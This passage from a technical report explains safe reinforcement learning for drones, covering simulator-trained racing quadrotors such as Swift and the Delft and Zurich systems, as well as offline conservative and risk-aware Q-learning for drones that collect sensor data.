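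The worst runs can also have much higher costs than the average. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs for a simulated car during training. With a standard Lagrangian method, the average cost was 16.65, but the worst tenth of runs had costs of 51 or more. The paper's own method lets the policy observe how much of its safety budget is left. This reduced the average to 0.22 and the cost of at least 99% of runs to zero, with little loss of task reward.

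The limit usually holds only towards the end of training, if at all. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) explains that the λ in use at any point in training may lead to an unsafe policy. Starting with a high λ helps, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that the policy may then learn too slowly. Wang and Boyle (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Distributional Representation for Trustworthy Quadrotor UAV Tracking Control*, note that such methods can be severely sensitive to the step size for λ and the threshold.

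In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that PPO with the standard λ update was over its cost limit for 68% of training in a simulated car task and 81% in a simulated racing-car task. They attribute this to λ being a running sum of past violations. It keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, by which time it may be too high, and it then takes many rounds to come down.

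Tan and colleagues prove that however long training has already run, their method will later produce a policy within any chosen margin of the collision limit. They don't prove that the final policy will be that close. The proof also assumes that step sizes shrink towards zero and that, whenever a policy is over the limit, some small change would reduce its cost at no less than some fixed rate.

### Why the method suits a simulator

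Tan and colleagues trained for 20,000 rounds with 256 simulated drones in nine-second flights. At one flight per drone per round, that is 5.1 million flights, or 12,800 hours in the air. Even if every policy during training had collided as rarely as the final one, there would have been about 22,500 collisions.

On a real drone, λ would rise only after collisions had happened, and its updates would be unreliable because they would be based on few flights. Suppose a team updates λ after every 20 flights and the true collision rate is 5%. The chance of seeing no collision in 20 flights is 36%, and λ then falls even though the policy exceeds its 2% limit. The method therefore gives weak protection to a drone that is still learning. This objection doesn't apply to policies trained under a limit on fixed recordings.

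Defenders of the method can answer that it was never meant to protect the drone during training. Tan and colleagues say that violations in simulation "carry no physical consequence" and that only the final policy has to be safe. A team can also save many policies during training, test each one in the simulator and keep one that meets the limit, so it doesn't matter much if λ oscillates. The team should then test the chosen policy on new flights, because its score may be partly luck when it is the best of many. A cost for near misses, like the one for distance to a pillar, can also raise λ before any collision.

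To reduce the oscillation, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) added two terms to λ, one that reacts to the current violation and one that reacts to how fast the cost is changing. The first term disappears as soon as the cost is back at its limit, so it leaves no excess penalty. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between this method and the standard update even after much tuning, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found modest improvements in most of their tests. Their own update, which also estimates disturbances and tightens the limit gradually, cut the time in violation from 68% to 42% and from 81% to 47%, but these levels are still far too high for a real aircraft.

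The reply about the final policy is convincing as long as the simulator is accurate. When Tan and colleagues moved their policy to Gazebo, a more realistic simulator, the average deepest intrusion into a pillar grew from 0.01 to 1.88 cm, and the worst was 9.7 cm. They suggest compensating by making the obstacles larger in the policy's map. A drone with a 15 cm radius would need about 25 cm added around each obstacle to cover its own size and that worst case, which would narrow the one-metre corridor on their real test course to half a metre.

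## Agile quadrotors trained in simulators corrected with flight data

Tan and colleagues' policy flew deeper into the pillars when they moved it to a more realistic simulator, and a real drone differs from any simulator in further ways. Engineers can measure some of these differences in ordinary flights and add them to the simulator. This makes the simulated flights more realistic, and crashes during training still happen only in simulation.

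Training in a simulator corrected with flight data is the strongest alternative to learning a policy directly from flight logs. Both approaches use recorded flights, but here the recordings train a model of the drone, and the policy learns from new trials inside that model. In the yard, Q-learning on the careful pilot's log sent the drone into the wall. With a simulator, the same log only has to show how often gusts push the drone south, because a map supplies the wall and the learner can hit the simulated wall as often as training requires. The Stanford helicopter team had already used a similar approach.

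### Randomising the simulated drone or correcting it

A team that doesn't know its drone's exact properties can train the policy on many slightly different drones. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for properties such as mass, drag and motor strength at the start of each training flight. The learner looks for the policy with the best average result:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

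Here ξ is one set of properties, p is the distribution the simulator draws it from, and J(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π on a drone with those properties. If the real drone's properties lie within the range, the policy has already been trained on similar drones.

Training across a range of simulated drones can make a policy overly cautious. Suppose a designer estimates that a drone can brake at 5 m/s² and randomises this by 30% in each direction. From a speed of 4 m/s, the simulated drone with the strongest braking stops in 1.2 metres and the one with the weakest in 2.3. A policy that can't identify which drone it is flying has to start braking 2.3 metres before a wall to avoid crashing any of them, although a drone that matches the estimate needs only 1.6 metres. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, describe this caution as a general drawback of randomisation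 for policies that don't adapt. They trained 1,000 policies for 1,000 different simulated quadrotors, then trained one small network to imitate them all. The network has a memory, so it can infer what kind of drone it is flying from the drone's first reactions. It controlled ten real quadrotors that weighed between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms.

Randomisation doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep the weakest drones from crashing, because training maximises the average score across all drones. If weak drones are rare, the policy with the highest average may be one that brakes late and crashes a few of them.

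A residual model corrects a single simulated drone. Researchers fit it to the difference between the acceleration recorded in real flights and the acceleration the physics model predicts. Suppose the physics model leaves out air resistance and predicts a forward acceleration of 6 m/s² when the drone is flying at 5 m/s, but the recorded acceleration is only 5 m/s². The correction at that speed is −1 m/s². If air resistance grows with the square of speed, the correction at 10 m/s should be −4 m/s². But if all the recordings come from flights at about 5 m/s, a method that averages the most similar recorded moments still returns −1 m/s². The simulator is then accurate at speeds the drone has flown but can be badly wrong at higher ones.

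### Fifty seconds of flight for Swift

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used residual models for Swift, an autonomous quadrotor that raced three human champions on a 75-metre lap with seven gates. They proceeded as follows:

1. A policy learned to race in a simulator over 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
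2. This policy flew the real drone around the track for three runs, or about 50 seconds in total. A motion-capture system told it where it was, so errors in the drone's own position estimate couldn't lead it into a gate.
3. The team compared the recordings with the simulator and fitted two corrections. One adjusts the simulated acceleration, using the average of the five most similar recorded moments. The other imitates the drone's errors in estimating its own position and motion, which grow at high speed because the camera images blur.
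4. The policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. It then raced using only its on-board sensors.

The acceleration correction used at most 1,000 recorded samples, so there were at least 20,000 simulated steps per sample. A second round of recording and retraining changed the policy very little.

In simulated tests with realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics, a policy trained with domain randomisation couldn't complete a single lap, while Swift's method succeeded. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. When given the same model of sensor errors, the other methods got further around the track, but only Swift completed it reliably. This test still favoured Swift slightly, because its sensor errors came from the model that Swift had trained on.

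Swift won 15 of its 25 races. It lost four by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower, so it lost nearly a third of its races to collisions. Swift couldn't detect its opponent, and a better model of its own aerodynamics would not have helped with that.

### The race in Abu Dhabi

Swift raced on a track where its team had a week of practice and a motion-capture system. An autonomous drone first won an independently organised race against human champions in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025. The win made news again in October 2026, when *Science Robotics* published the study behind it. Some of that coverage misdates the race. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) places it in November 2025.

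The winning system came from Delft University of Technology. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone weighing just under a kilogram, with one camera and a motion sensor. The organisers built the aircraft and allowed no external positioning system. The drone had to fly two laps through eleven gates, and it reached 100 km/h.

Its policy sets the speed of each motor directly, 500 times per second. Before training it in simulation with PPO, the team recorded fast flights and fitted the simulated drone's properties to them. They then randomised those properties around the fitted values, in most cases by 40 to 50%, to cover errors in the fitted model. The drone finished the fastest lap even though the measured forces sometimes differed from the fitted model by more than 30%.

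The simulated gates also included a safety margin. The real openings were 1.5 metres wide, but the simulated ones were only 40 to 55 cm wide, and the simulator treated the drone as a single point. A policy that barely cleared a 45 cm gate in training would keep the drone's centre more than half a metre from the real frame.

The drone won the individual time trial and then the knockout against human pilots, with a fastest time of 16.56 seconds. The official results list no finishing time for its three human opponents in their heats against it, or for the drone in the final. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, it came up behind slower aircraft, couldn't detect them and flew into one.

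Bahnam and colleagues are unusually open about their other failures. The last row of this table may include flights from the first two.

| Flights | Result | Reported causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest and most reliable policy | 38 of 43 succeeded | Mostly development or hardware problems |
| Policy that won the time trial | 5 of 7 succeeded | An overloaded accelerometer in both crashes |
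| Flights with interference on the camera cable | 8 of 10 avoided a crash | Lost or corrupted images |

Even the most reliable policy's record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 23%. The causes of the failures matter more than the rate, because they involved the accelerometer and the camera cable, which the training simulator did not include. Sharp turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the drone lost track of its position. The team then ran the physics model on board, so that the drone used the model instead of the accelerometer when the two disagreed strongly. Replaying the log of a crashed flight with this change gave an accurate path into the gate, and the next three flights succeeded. The replayed log is better evidence for the fix than the three successes, which rule out only failure rates above 63%.

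An early policy also overheated the motors by switching them between minimum and maximum power. The simulator did not model motor temperature, so the policy received no penalty for this behaviour until the team added one for abrupt commands.

In the simulator, with every property randomised by 30%, each policy completed about 90% of 100 flights. Simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but Bahnam and colleagues found simulated crash rates less predictive because the simulator didn't reproduce errors in the drone's vision. This seriously limits the use of such a simulator to establish safety, even if it is accurate enough to train a policy that wins races.

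The drone also depended on knowing the course. The study describes a map of the gates that the drone used to work out its position, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that it flew without a preloaded map. The simulator also used the competition track. The policy chose its own path and speed between the gates, so it planned trajectories, but only for that track.

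The human pilot Minchan Kim won the next contest in January 2026, beating a drone from the team TII Racing in a best-of-nine final, as Dajani (2026) reported in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Each had won four runs before the deciding one, in which the autonomous drone clipped a gate and failed to recover, according to DroneDJ. Human pilots can often keep flying after a minor collision. Swift and the Delft drone had little chance to learn this, because their simulated flights ended at the first collision with a gate.

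### Correcting the simulator during the flight

Both racing teams froze their policies before the race. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from the University of Zurich group that built Swift, kept correcting the simulator and retraining the policy while the drone was in the air. Their 192-gram quadrotor follows a given path, so the policy learns how to fly that path and how fast, but not where to go.

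The drone starts with a slow, cautious policy that takes seconds to train on a simple physics model. A computer on the ground then repeats a cycle of about nine seconds, three to update the correction to the physics model and six to retrain the policy in the corrected simulator. Meanwhile, the drone keeps flying under the previous policy.

The corrected model predicts the drone's acceleration as

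$$\dot{v} = c\,R\,e_3 - g\,e_3 + a_{\text{res}}$$

Here v is velocity, c is the commanded thrust divided by the drone's mass, R is the drone's orientation, e₃ is the upward direction, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms are textbook physics. The last, a_res, comes from a neural network that takes the drone's position, velocity, orientation and current command as inputs. Because position is an input, the network can learn that the air pushes the drone only when it is in front of a fan. A second output corrects the rotation, since the drone doesn't turn exactly as fast as the policy commands.

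Ren and colleagues trained the network by predicting the drone's state one time step ahead and comparing the prediction with the measured state. They chose this over fitting accelerations directly because measured accelerations are noisy. They also limited how sharply the correction can change between similar inputs, which keeps small errors from growing out of control over many steps.

### Short simulated flights from the drone's real position

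Prediction errors still accumulate. If the model's acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.5 m/s², its predicted position is off by 6 cm after half a second and by 2.25 metres after three seconds. On a long simulated flight, the learner would adapt to dynamics the real drone doesn't have and might exploit the model's mistakes. Abbeel and Ng's bound for the helicopters weakens on long flights in the same way.

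Ren and colleagues therefore start each simulated flight from the real drone's latest measured state and stop it after a short time. Their simulator is differentiable, like the one Tan and colleagues used, and the computer adjusts the policy using gradients from many simulated flights run in parallel.

Offline reinforcement learning would use the same recordings to judge how good each recorded action is. The Zurich system uses them only to model how the drone responds to commands. The policy can then try commands in simulation that are not in the recordings, and the results are useful as long as the corrected model is accurate for those commands.

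### A timetable that tightens

The drone doesn't get faster just because its policy improves, since the path comes with a timetable. Ren and colleagues added a time-scale α that stretches or compresses it:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(\tau;\alpha) = p_{\text{path}}(\tau/\alpha)$$

Here p_ref is where the drone should be at time τ, and p_path is the original path. With α = 0.5, the drone has to fly the same path in half the time, which doubles its speeds and quadruples its accelerations. Raising the speed from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s multiplies the accelerations by about 13.

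The computer changes α in small steps to reduce this score:

$$J(\alpha) = \lambda_{\text{speed}}\,\alpha + \lambda_{\text{safe}}\sum_k \Psi\big(E_k(\alpha) - E_{\text{th}}\big), \qquad \Psi(z) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\big(1+e^{\kappa z}\big)$$

The first term rewards a tighter timetable. E_k is the tracking error at step k, or how far the drone is from its planned position and orientation, and E_th is the error threshold. The barrier function Ψ is almost flat well below the threshold and rises steadily above it, and κ sets how sharp the bend is.

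Suppose the threshold is 35 cm and κ is 20. At an error of 15 cm, the barrier has 2% of its full slope, so the first term dominates and the computer tightens the timetable. The barrier has half its full slope at 35 cm and 98% at 55 cm, where the computer slows the timetable down if the safety weight is large enough. The recordings show the error only at the current α, so the computer uses the corrected model to estimate how a slightly different α would change the error.

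Speed is therefore the only thing the real drone deliberately explores. Its peak speed rose by about 11% per update on average, so for each update the model had to be accurate only slightly beyond the speeds already recorded. Swift's simulator, by contrast, had to be accurate at racing speed from the start.

Ψ is a penalty with a fixed weight, despite the name "barrier", so the drone can exceed the threshold and will do so regularly if the designer sets the safety weight too low. The threshold also limits the distance from the planned path, not from obstacles. If the path passes 30 cm from a wall, the drone can hit the wall while its tracking error is still within the threshold.

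### From 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second

The team tested the system on a straight back-and-forth course, the "shuttle", and on a figure-eight. For comparison, they calculated the fastest lap an ideal drone could fly, once with the real drone's command limits and once with limits only on the thrust of each rotor.

| | Shuttle | Figure-eight |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at the start | 2.0 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
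| Peak speed after about 100 seconds of flight | 7.3 m/s | 7.2 m/s |
| Lap time reached | 2.30 s | 2.60 s |
| Ideal lap with the same command limits | 1.49 s | 2.24 s |
| Ideal lap with rotor limits only | 1.42 s | 2.02 s |

On the figure-eight, the drone came within 16% of the best possible time under its command limits. By then the policy was constantly commanding the highest rotation rate the software allowed. The shuttle lap took 54% longer than the ideal, which Ren and colleagues attribute to delays, abrupt reversals and air resistance that the calculation omits.

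In another test, the drone had to visit three landmarks while a fan blew across its route. After about two minutes of training, it completed this inspection mission in 7 seconds instead of 12.

The team also tested the drone with clipped propellers, with a 60-gram payload that made it 31% heavier, and with both. Each change caused large tracking errors at first, but a single update of the correction removed most of them. The drone then sped up until it reached a new, lower limit. Domain randomisation would have needed a range wide enough to include clipped propellers, which would have made the policy fly the intact drone more cautiously.

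In simulation, Ren and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked the learned correction, corrected only acceleration, or didn't start from the measured state. The full system flew the fastest laps, but every version kept its tracking error below the threshold of 35 cm. All of them used the adjustable timetable, so the comparison can't show how many crashes it prevented. With the timetable, an inaccurate model made the drone slow rather than unsafe in these tests. In a simulated wind of 5 m/s, the version without a correction levelled off at 4.7 m/s, while the full system reached 6.8 m/s.

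The real flights are impressive evidence that a drone can learn at high speed within minutes, but weaker evidence of safety. Ren and colleagues write that the drone "reliably executes agile maneuvers" but give no crash count. A motion-capture system in the arena reported the drone's position 100 times per second, and the learning ran on a powerful graphics card on the ground. They acknowledge that the method assumes accurate position estimates with little delay and can't yet change the path to avoid an obstacle. The correction also learns only from normal flight, so it has little data on states near the limits of control. They propose that the drone actively explore uncertain states in future work, which would bring back some of the risk the simulator was meant to remove.

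### Where simulated crashes are enough

Simulation can replace dangerous trials when the danger is simple to describe and the model's errors are easy to measure. Gates and pillars have known shapes, and the simulator doesn't need to model a collision in detail if the training flight ends there. The forces missing from the model vary fairly smoothly with speed, so a minute or two of flight is enough to measure most of them. Every crash in Swift's 120 million training steps also happened in simulation.

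A new policy can still make mistakes on its first real flight, and each team found a way to make them less harmful. Swift's team used motion capture, the Delft team flew a slower policy after repairs, and the Zurich drone started at 2 m/s. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a test in which a real quadrotor flies in an empty room while a simulator shows it virtual obstacles. A steering error then causes a virtual collision, although the drone can still lose control and hit the floor.

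People are much harder to simulate than pillars. A pedestrian may stop, duck or reach for the drone, and a simulator can't calculate which from the laws of physics. A team could fit a model of pedestrians to recordings, but recordings in which the drone keeps its distance show little about what people do when it comes close. Collecting that data would require the dangerous trials that the simulator was supposed to avoid.

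Unfamiliar weather poses a similar problem because a correction reflects only the conditions in the data used to fit it. The Zurich drone adapted to steady wind from a fan, and its simulated counterpart also adapted to steady wind. A residual model fitted to dry flights would not have accounted for the rain that caused lidar errors on Amazon's test drones. Updating the model in flight helps only if the drone stays in the air long enough to record the new conditions.

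Radio and timing faults can make a drone fail even when its flight model is accurate. The Zurich drone received 50 commands per second from the ground. At 7.3 m/s it travels 15 cm between commands, but it would travel 3.7 metres during a half-second break in the link. A simulator can include such breaks if their length and location are known. An Illinois team that took its software to Abu Dhabi found that sensor delays on the supplied drone varied too much, and its drone crashed in a test flight, according to the Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*.

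These methods handle damaged hardware with partial success. The Zurich system coped with clipped propellers, but they had been clipped before take-off and the drone could start slowly. If a propeller broke at 7.3 m/s, the drone would travel about 66 metres in the nine seconds before its next policy was ready. The network that Eschmann and colleagues trained adapts within milliseconds, so it is better suited to sudden changes, but only if the changed drone resembles the quadrotors used in training.

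A company's flight logs may hold information about hazards like these that no simulator contains. Thousands of deliveries would include radio dropouts, odd gusts and encounters with people, even though nobody could write down the rules behind them. But the logs would contain few crashes or manoeuvres near the limits of control, the conditions a simulator can supply most easily.

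## Data-collecting drones trained only on recorded data

A company with thousands of logged flights could also skip the simulator and train a policy directly on the logs. Eslam Eldeeb and Hirley Alves of the University of Oulu in Finland, with several colleagues, tried a version of this in studies published from 2024 to 2026. Their simulated drones collect data from ground sensors and choose their own routes around or through a hazardous area. The policies learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions, and the best spend much less time in the hazardous area than the online learner that produced the recordings. But that learner explored by trial and error in a simulator, so its recordings differ from a careful pilot's logs.

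### Fresh readings and a risky shortcut

The sensors have little power, and they need more of it to transmit to a distant drone. The drone therefore has to fly close to them, but it can't stay near one sensor for long because the readings from the others go out of date. Age of information measures how out of date a sensor's readings are. *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues, 2024) sets a sensor's age to 1 when a drone collects its data and otherwise raises it by 1 per time step, up to a maximum of 100. If a drone visits a sensor at step 10 and again at step 16, the age rises from 1 at step 10 to 6 at step 15, then returns to 1 at step 16.

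The drones fly at a constant height of 100 metres over a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each 100 metres wide. The learning problem has these parts:

- The state is the position of every drone and the age of every sensor's data.
- An action combines a move (north, south, east, west or hover) with the choice of one sensor to collect from, or none. With ten sensors, each drone has 5 × 11 = 55 possible actions.
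- The reward falls as the data get older and as the sensors use more power:

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} A_t^m \;-\; \lambda \sum_{m} P_t^m$$

Here M is the number of sensors, A is a sensor's age, P is the power it uses to transmit, and λ sets how much power matters compared with age. The power grows with the square of the sensor's distance from the drone, so a sensor 300 metres to the side needs ten times as much as one directly below.

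The risk area is a block of 5 by 4 squares in the middle of the grid. It can represent a place where collisions are likely or the radio signal is blocked. Each time step with a drone inside carries a 10% chance of a large penalty, which doesn't end the flight. The state doesn't include the area's location, so a policy can learn to avoid the area only from penalties recorded there.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

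In the yard, Q-learning on the careful pilot's log failed because an untried action kept its starting value of 0. A neural network has a related problem because it estimates the values of unrecorded actions from similar recorded ones. Some of these estimates are too high, and the max term in the Q-learning update picks the highest.

Suppose all 55 actions in some state are worth the same, and the network's estimates have random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 55 estimates is then typically about 2.3 too high, and the update carries this excess into the estimates for earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.99, an excess of 2.3 at every step can add up to more than 200.

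Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner that overestimates an action's value can't correct the error by trying the action, so it keeps building on it. In *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) tested an earlier offline method on a simulated walking robot. The method estimated its own policy's value at about 770,000, but the true value was about 118.

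*Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for 6G Communications* (Eldeeb and Alves, 2026) describes three drones that collect data from 15 sensors after training on 20% of an online learner's recorded experience. Ordinary Q-learning on these recordings gave a worse combination of data age and power than moving at random.

### Pushing down the actions nobody recorded

Conservative Q-learning, the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, adds a second term to the usual squared error:

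$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)^2 + \alpha\Big[\log \sum_{\tilde a} e^{Q(s,\tilde a)} - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The software averages this loss over the recorded transitions. The symbol ã runs over all possible actions, and α sets the strength of the extra term. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the term in square brackets is large when some action looks much better than the recorded one.

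Suppose a drone can go north, hover or go east, with estimated values of 5, 4 and 9, and the log contains only "north". The logarithm is log(e⁵ + e⁴ + e⁹) ≈ 9.02, so the extra term is 9.02 − 5 = 4.02 when α is 1. Training reduces the loss by moving each value in proportion to its effect on it:

| Action | In the log | Estimated value | Push from the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Yes | 5 | Up, 0.98 |
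| Hover | No | 4 | Down, 0.01 |
| East | No | 9 | Down, 0.98 |

Nearly all of the downward push falls on "east", the unrecorded action that looked best. The squared error keeps the value of "north" from rising far by pulling it back towards what the recordings support, but nothing in the log pulls the value of "east" back up. Once the values of "east" and "hover" have fallen to 1 and 0, the extra term is only about 0.02 and has little further effect.

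Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the learned value of the policy in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This value is an average over the policy's actions, so the values of individual actions can still be too high. The required α is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings of a state, so four times as many recordings halve it. For simplicity, they assume that every action appears in the data for every recorded state. A careful pilot's log breaks this assumption beside the wall, where "south" never appears.

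Conservative Q-learning also lowers the estimated value of good actions if they are missing from the recorded data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that the method tends to underestimate values too much.

The extra term in conservative Q-learning favours recorded actions, including risky ones, so a "conservative" drone doesn't necessarily avoid danger. In Eldeeb and colleagues' test with three drones, a drone was in the risk area in 17.7% of time steps under conservative Q-learning, compared with 11.83% under the online learner whose data it used.

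### Judging a route by its worst outcomes

A policy may fly through the risk area partly because Q-learning compares average results. Suppose a shortcut through the area has a 10% chance of losing 100 points, and a detour always loses 12. The shortcut loses 10 points on average, so a learner that maximises the average takes it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, which Eldeeb and colleagues set at 15%. Out of 100 trips through the area, ten lose 100 points each and the rest lose nothing, so the worst 15 trips lose an average of (10 × 100 + 5 × 0)/15 = 66.7 points.

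| Loss in points | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely result | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 10 | 12 |
| Average of the worst 15% | 66.7 | 12 |

By this measure the detour is clearly better. In this example it wins for any worst fraction below 83%, so the exact choice of 15% matters little. The general formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\xi = \frac{1}{\xi}\int_0^{\xi} F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here ξ is the chosen fraction, and F⁻¹(u) is a quantile of the total reward, the level that a fraction u of flights don't exceed. With ξ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average.

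An ordinary Q-function can't supply these quantiles because it stores only one number per action. Quantile regression trains the network to output several quantiles for each action. For the 5% quantile, each outcome above the current estimate pulls it up with a weight of 0.05, and each outcome below pulls it down with a weight of 0.95. On the shortcut, 90% of outcomes pull the estimate up with a total force of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the other 10% pull it down with a total force of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the estimate falls to −100. For the median, both weights are 0.5, so the upward pull is stronger and the estimate settles at 0.

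Eldeeb and colleagues estimate the CVaR by averaging quantiles spread evenly over the worst 15% of outcomes. With three quantiles, at 2.5%, 7.5% and 12.5%, the shortcut's values are −100, −100 and 0, which average −66.7, as in the calculation above. The drone takes the action with the highest average. Each quantile also gets the extra term from conservative Q-learning, so an unrecorded action can't look safe just because the log shows no bad outcome for it. Ma and colleagues had already combined the two ideas for single robots, and Eldeeb and colleagues extended this to several drones.

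The method depends on the log containing enough bad outcomes. If the drones in the log spent only 20 time steps in the risk area, there is a 12% chance that they never received a penalty, in which case the shortcut would appear to carry no penalty. For an accident that happens on one flight in 1,000, a log of 1,000 flights has a 37% chance of containing no example.

Even when the log contains bad outcomes, estimates based on a few of them are noisy. On one set of recordings from a simulated walking robot, Ma and colleagues found that training a policy to improve its worst 10% of outcomes gave worse results than training it to improve the average, even when they judged both policies by their worst 10% of runs. They suggest that the higher variance of CVaR estimates makes training unstable.

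Another difficulty is that "worst" can refer to the whole flight or only to what is still ahead. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) distinguishes the risk of the total cost from risk assessed stage by stage. Suppose half of all flights lose 200 points to bad weather early on. The worst 15% of flights are then all among these, so the CVaR of the whole flight doesn't change if the drones that avoided the weather take the shortcut. A drone that recalculates the worst 15% from its current state, as in Eldeeb and colleagues' method, still takes the detour. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) describes problems in how earlier methods optimise CVaR, and notes that one proposed fix came without a convergence proof. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) gives a method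 for whole-flight CVaR with such a proof, but its experiments cover only problems small enough for a table.

### From 10% of the time to 1%

Eldeeb and Alves (2025), in *Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Communications*, trained a single drone serving ten sensors on 3,000 recorded transitions. In 100 test flights, the policy trained with conservative quantile regression spent 1% of its time steps in the risk area, compared with 10% for the online learner, and earned a higher reward. Ordinary Q-learning and quantile regression without the conservative term both failed to learn a useful policy from the same data.

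The online learner spends 10% of its time in the risk area, and each step there carries a 10% chance of a penalty. Eldeeb and Alves write that the two figures are equal, but this is a coincidence, because the first measures where the drone flies and the second measures the risk while it is there. If a flight lasts 100 steps and ten of them are in the risk area, the drone can expect one penalty on average and has a 65% chance of at least one. With only one step in the area, the chance is 10%.

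The comparison with the online learner doesn't show that learning from recordings makes a drone safer than learning from new flights, because the two methods differed in more than their data. The online learner maximised the average reward, while the offline method modelled the whole range of outcomes. An online learner that took account of bad outcomes might have avoided the area just as well.

The earlier test with three drones and 15 sensors separates these effects better. Eldeeb and colleagues trained all the offline policies in this table on 6% of the online learner's transitions:

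| Method | Average return | Average of worst 15% | Time steps with a drone in the risk area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learner | −1.56 | −1.96 | 11.83% |
| Ordinary Q-learning, offline | −4.90 | −5.49 | 8.29% |
| Quantile regression only | −4.30 | −4.57 | 6.85% |
| Conservative Q-learning | −3.85 | −4.47 | 17.70% |
| Both combined, for the average | −1.40 | −2.18 | 8.56% |
| Both combined, for the worst 15% | −1.36 | −1.85 | 5.83% |

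The last two policies learned from the same data with the same method, except that one maximised the average return and the other the CVaR. Aiming at the worst 15% cut the time in the risk area by about a third without lowering the average return. Each figure comes from 100 test flights and has no reported spread, so the small difference in average return could be due to chance.

Ordinary Q-learning kept the drones out of the risk area more often than the online learner did, but its return was very poor. The percentage of time steps spent in the risk area means little without the return, because a drone that hovers in a corner for the whole flight never enters the area. The percentage also depends on the number of drones, because a time step counts if any drone is inside. If three drones each spend 2% of their time there independently, the percentage is 5.9%.

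Caution reduced returns more when Eldeeb and colleagues trained each drone separately than when they trained the drones jointly. With separate training, policies optimized for the worst 15% of outcomes had a lower average return than policies optimized for the average outcome. A drone trained separately receives the shared reward but can't determine whether its own action or another drone's caused a penalty. Joint training models the team's value as the sum of the drones' contributions, Q = Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃, and updates all three networks using the error in that sum.

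In 2021, Ma and colleagues used recorded data to train a policy to do well in the worst 10% of outcomes. In their simulation, a point had to reach a goal, and a region on the way carried a small chance of a high cost. The online learner that produced the data spent 94 time steps in the region over 100 test flights. The offline policy never entered it and had a better average return, although no recorded flight showed this cautious behaviour. An offline learner can do this by joining parts of different flights. If one recorded flight goes halfway round the region before turning into it, and another passes the same point and continues safely to the goal, Q-learning can connect the two safe parts.

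The method was less successful with a simulated four-legged robot, where its policy still spent 348 time steps in the risky region over 100 flights, compared with 2,247 for the online learner.

### Taking experience to a new site

A policy trained for one farm isn't much use at another where the sensors and the risk area are in different places. Meta-learning uses recordings from several sites to find starting values for the network that adapt quickly to a new one. The method used in the Oulu studies works as follows:

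1. For each training site, the software copies the current starting weights and adjusts the copy using some of that site's recordings.
2. It measures the adjusted copy's error on other recordings from the same site.
3. It changes the original starting weights so that these errors shrink, and repeats the process.
4. At a new site, the policy begins with the resulting weights and trains briefly on recordings from there.

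In symbols, with θ for the starting weights, Tᵤ for site u and η₁ and η₂ for the step sizes, the two updates are

$$\theta'_u = \theta - \eta_1 \nabla_\theta L(T_u;\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_2 \nabla_\theta \sum_u L(T_u;\theta'_u)$$

Suppose the network has a single weight whose ideal value is 2 at one site and 6 at another, and each adjustment covers half the distance to the ideal. The best starting weight is then 4. At a new site with an ideal value of 5, one adjustment brings the weight from 4 to 4.5, but from a random start at −5 it would only reach 0. If the new site's ideal value is 40, starting at 4 barely helps. Eldeeb and Alves's 2026 overview lists the assumption that new tasks resemble the old ones among the open problems.

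*Meta-Offline and Distributional Multi-Agent RL for Risk-Aware Decision-Making* (Eldeeb and Alves, 2025) describes two drones that serve ten sensors. The networks were first trained on ten sites, then trained offline for 20 rounds for each of 100 new sites.

| Training | Starting weights | Time in the risk area | Average age of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone separately | Random | 13.34% | 18.8 |
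| Each drone separately | From other sites | 4.24% | 10.9 |
| Both drones jointly | Random | 12.20% | 16.3 |
| Both drones jointly | From other sites | 3.79% | 8.3 |

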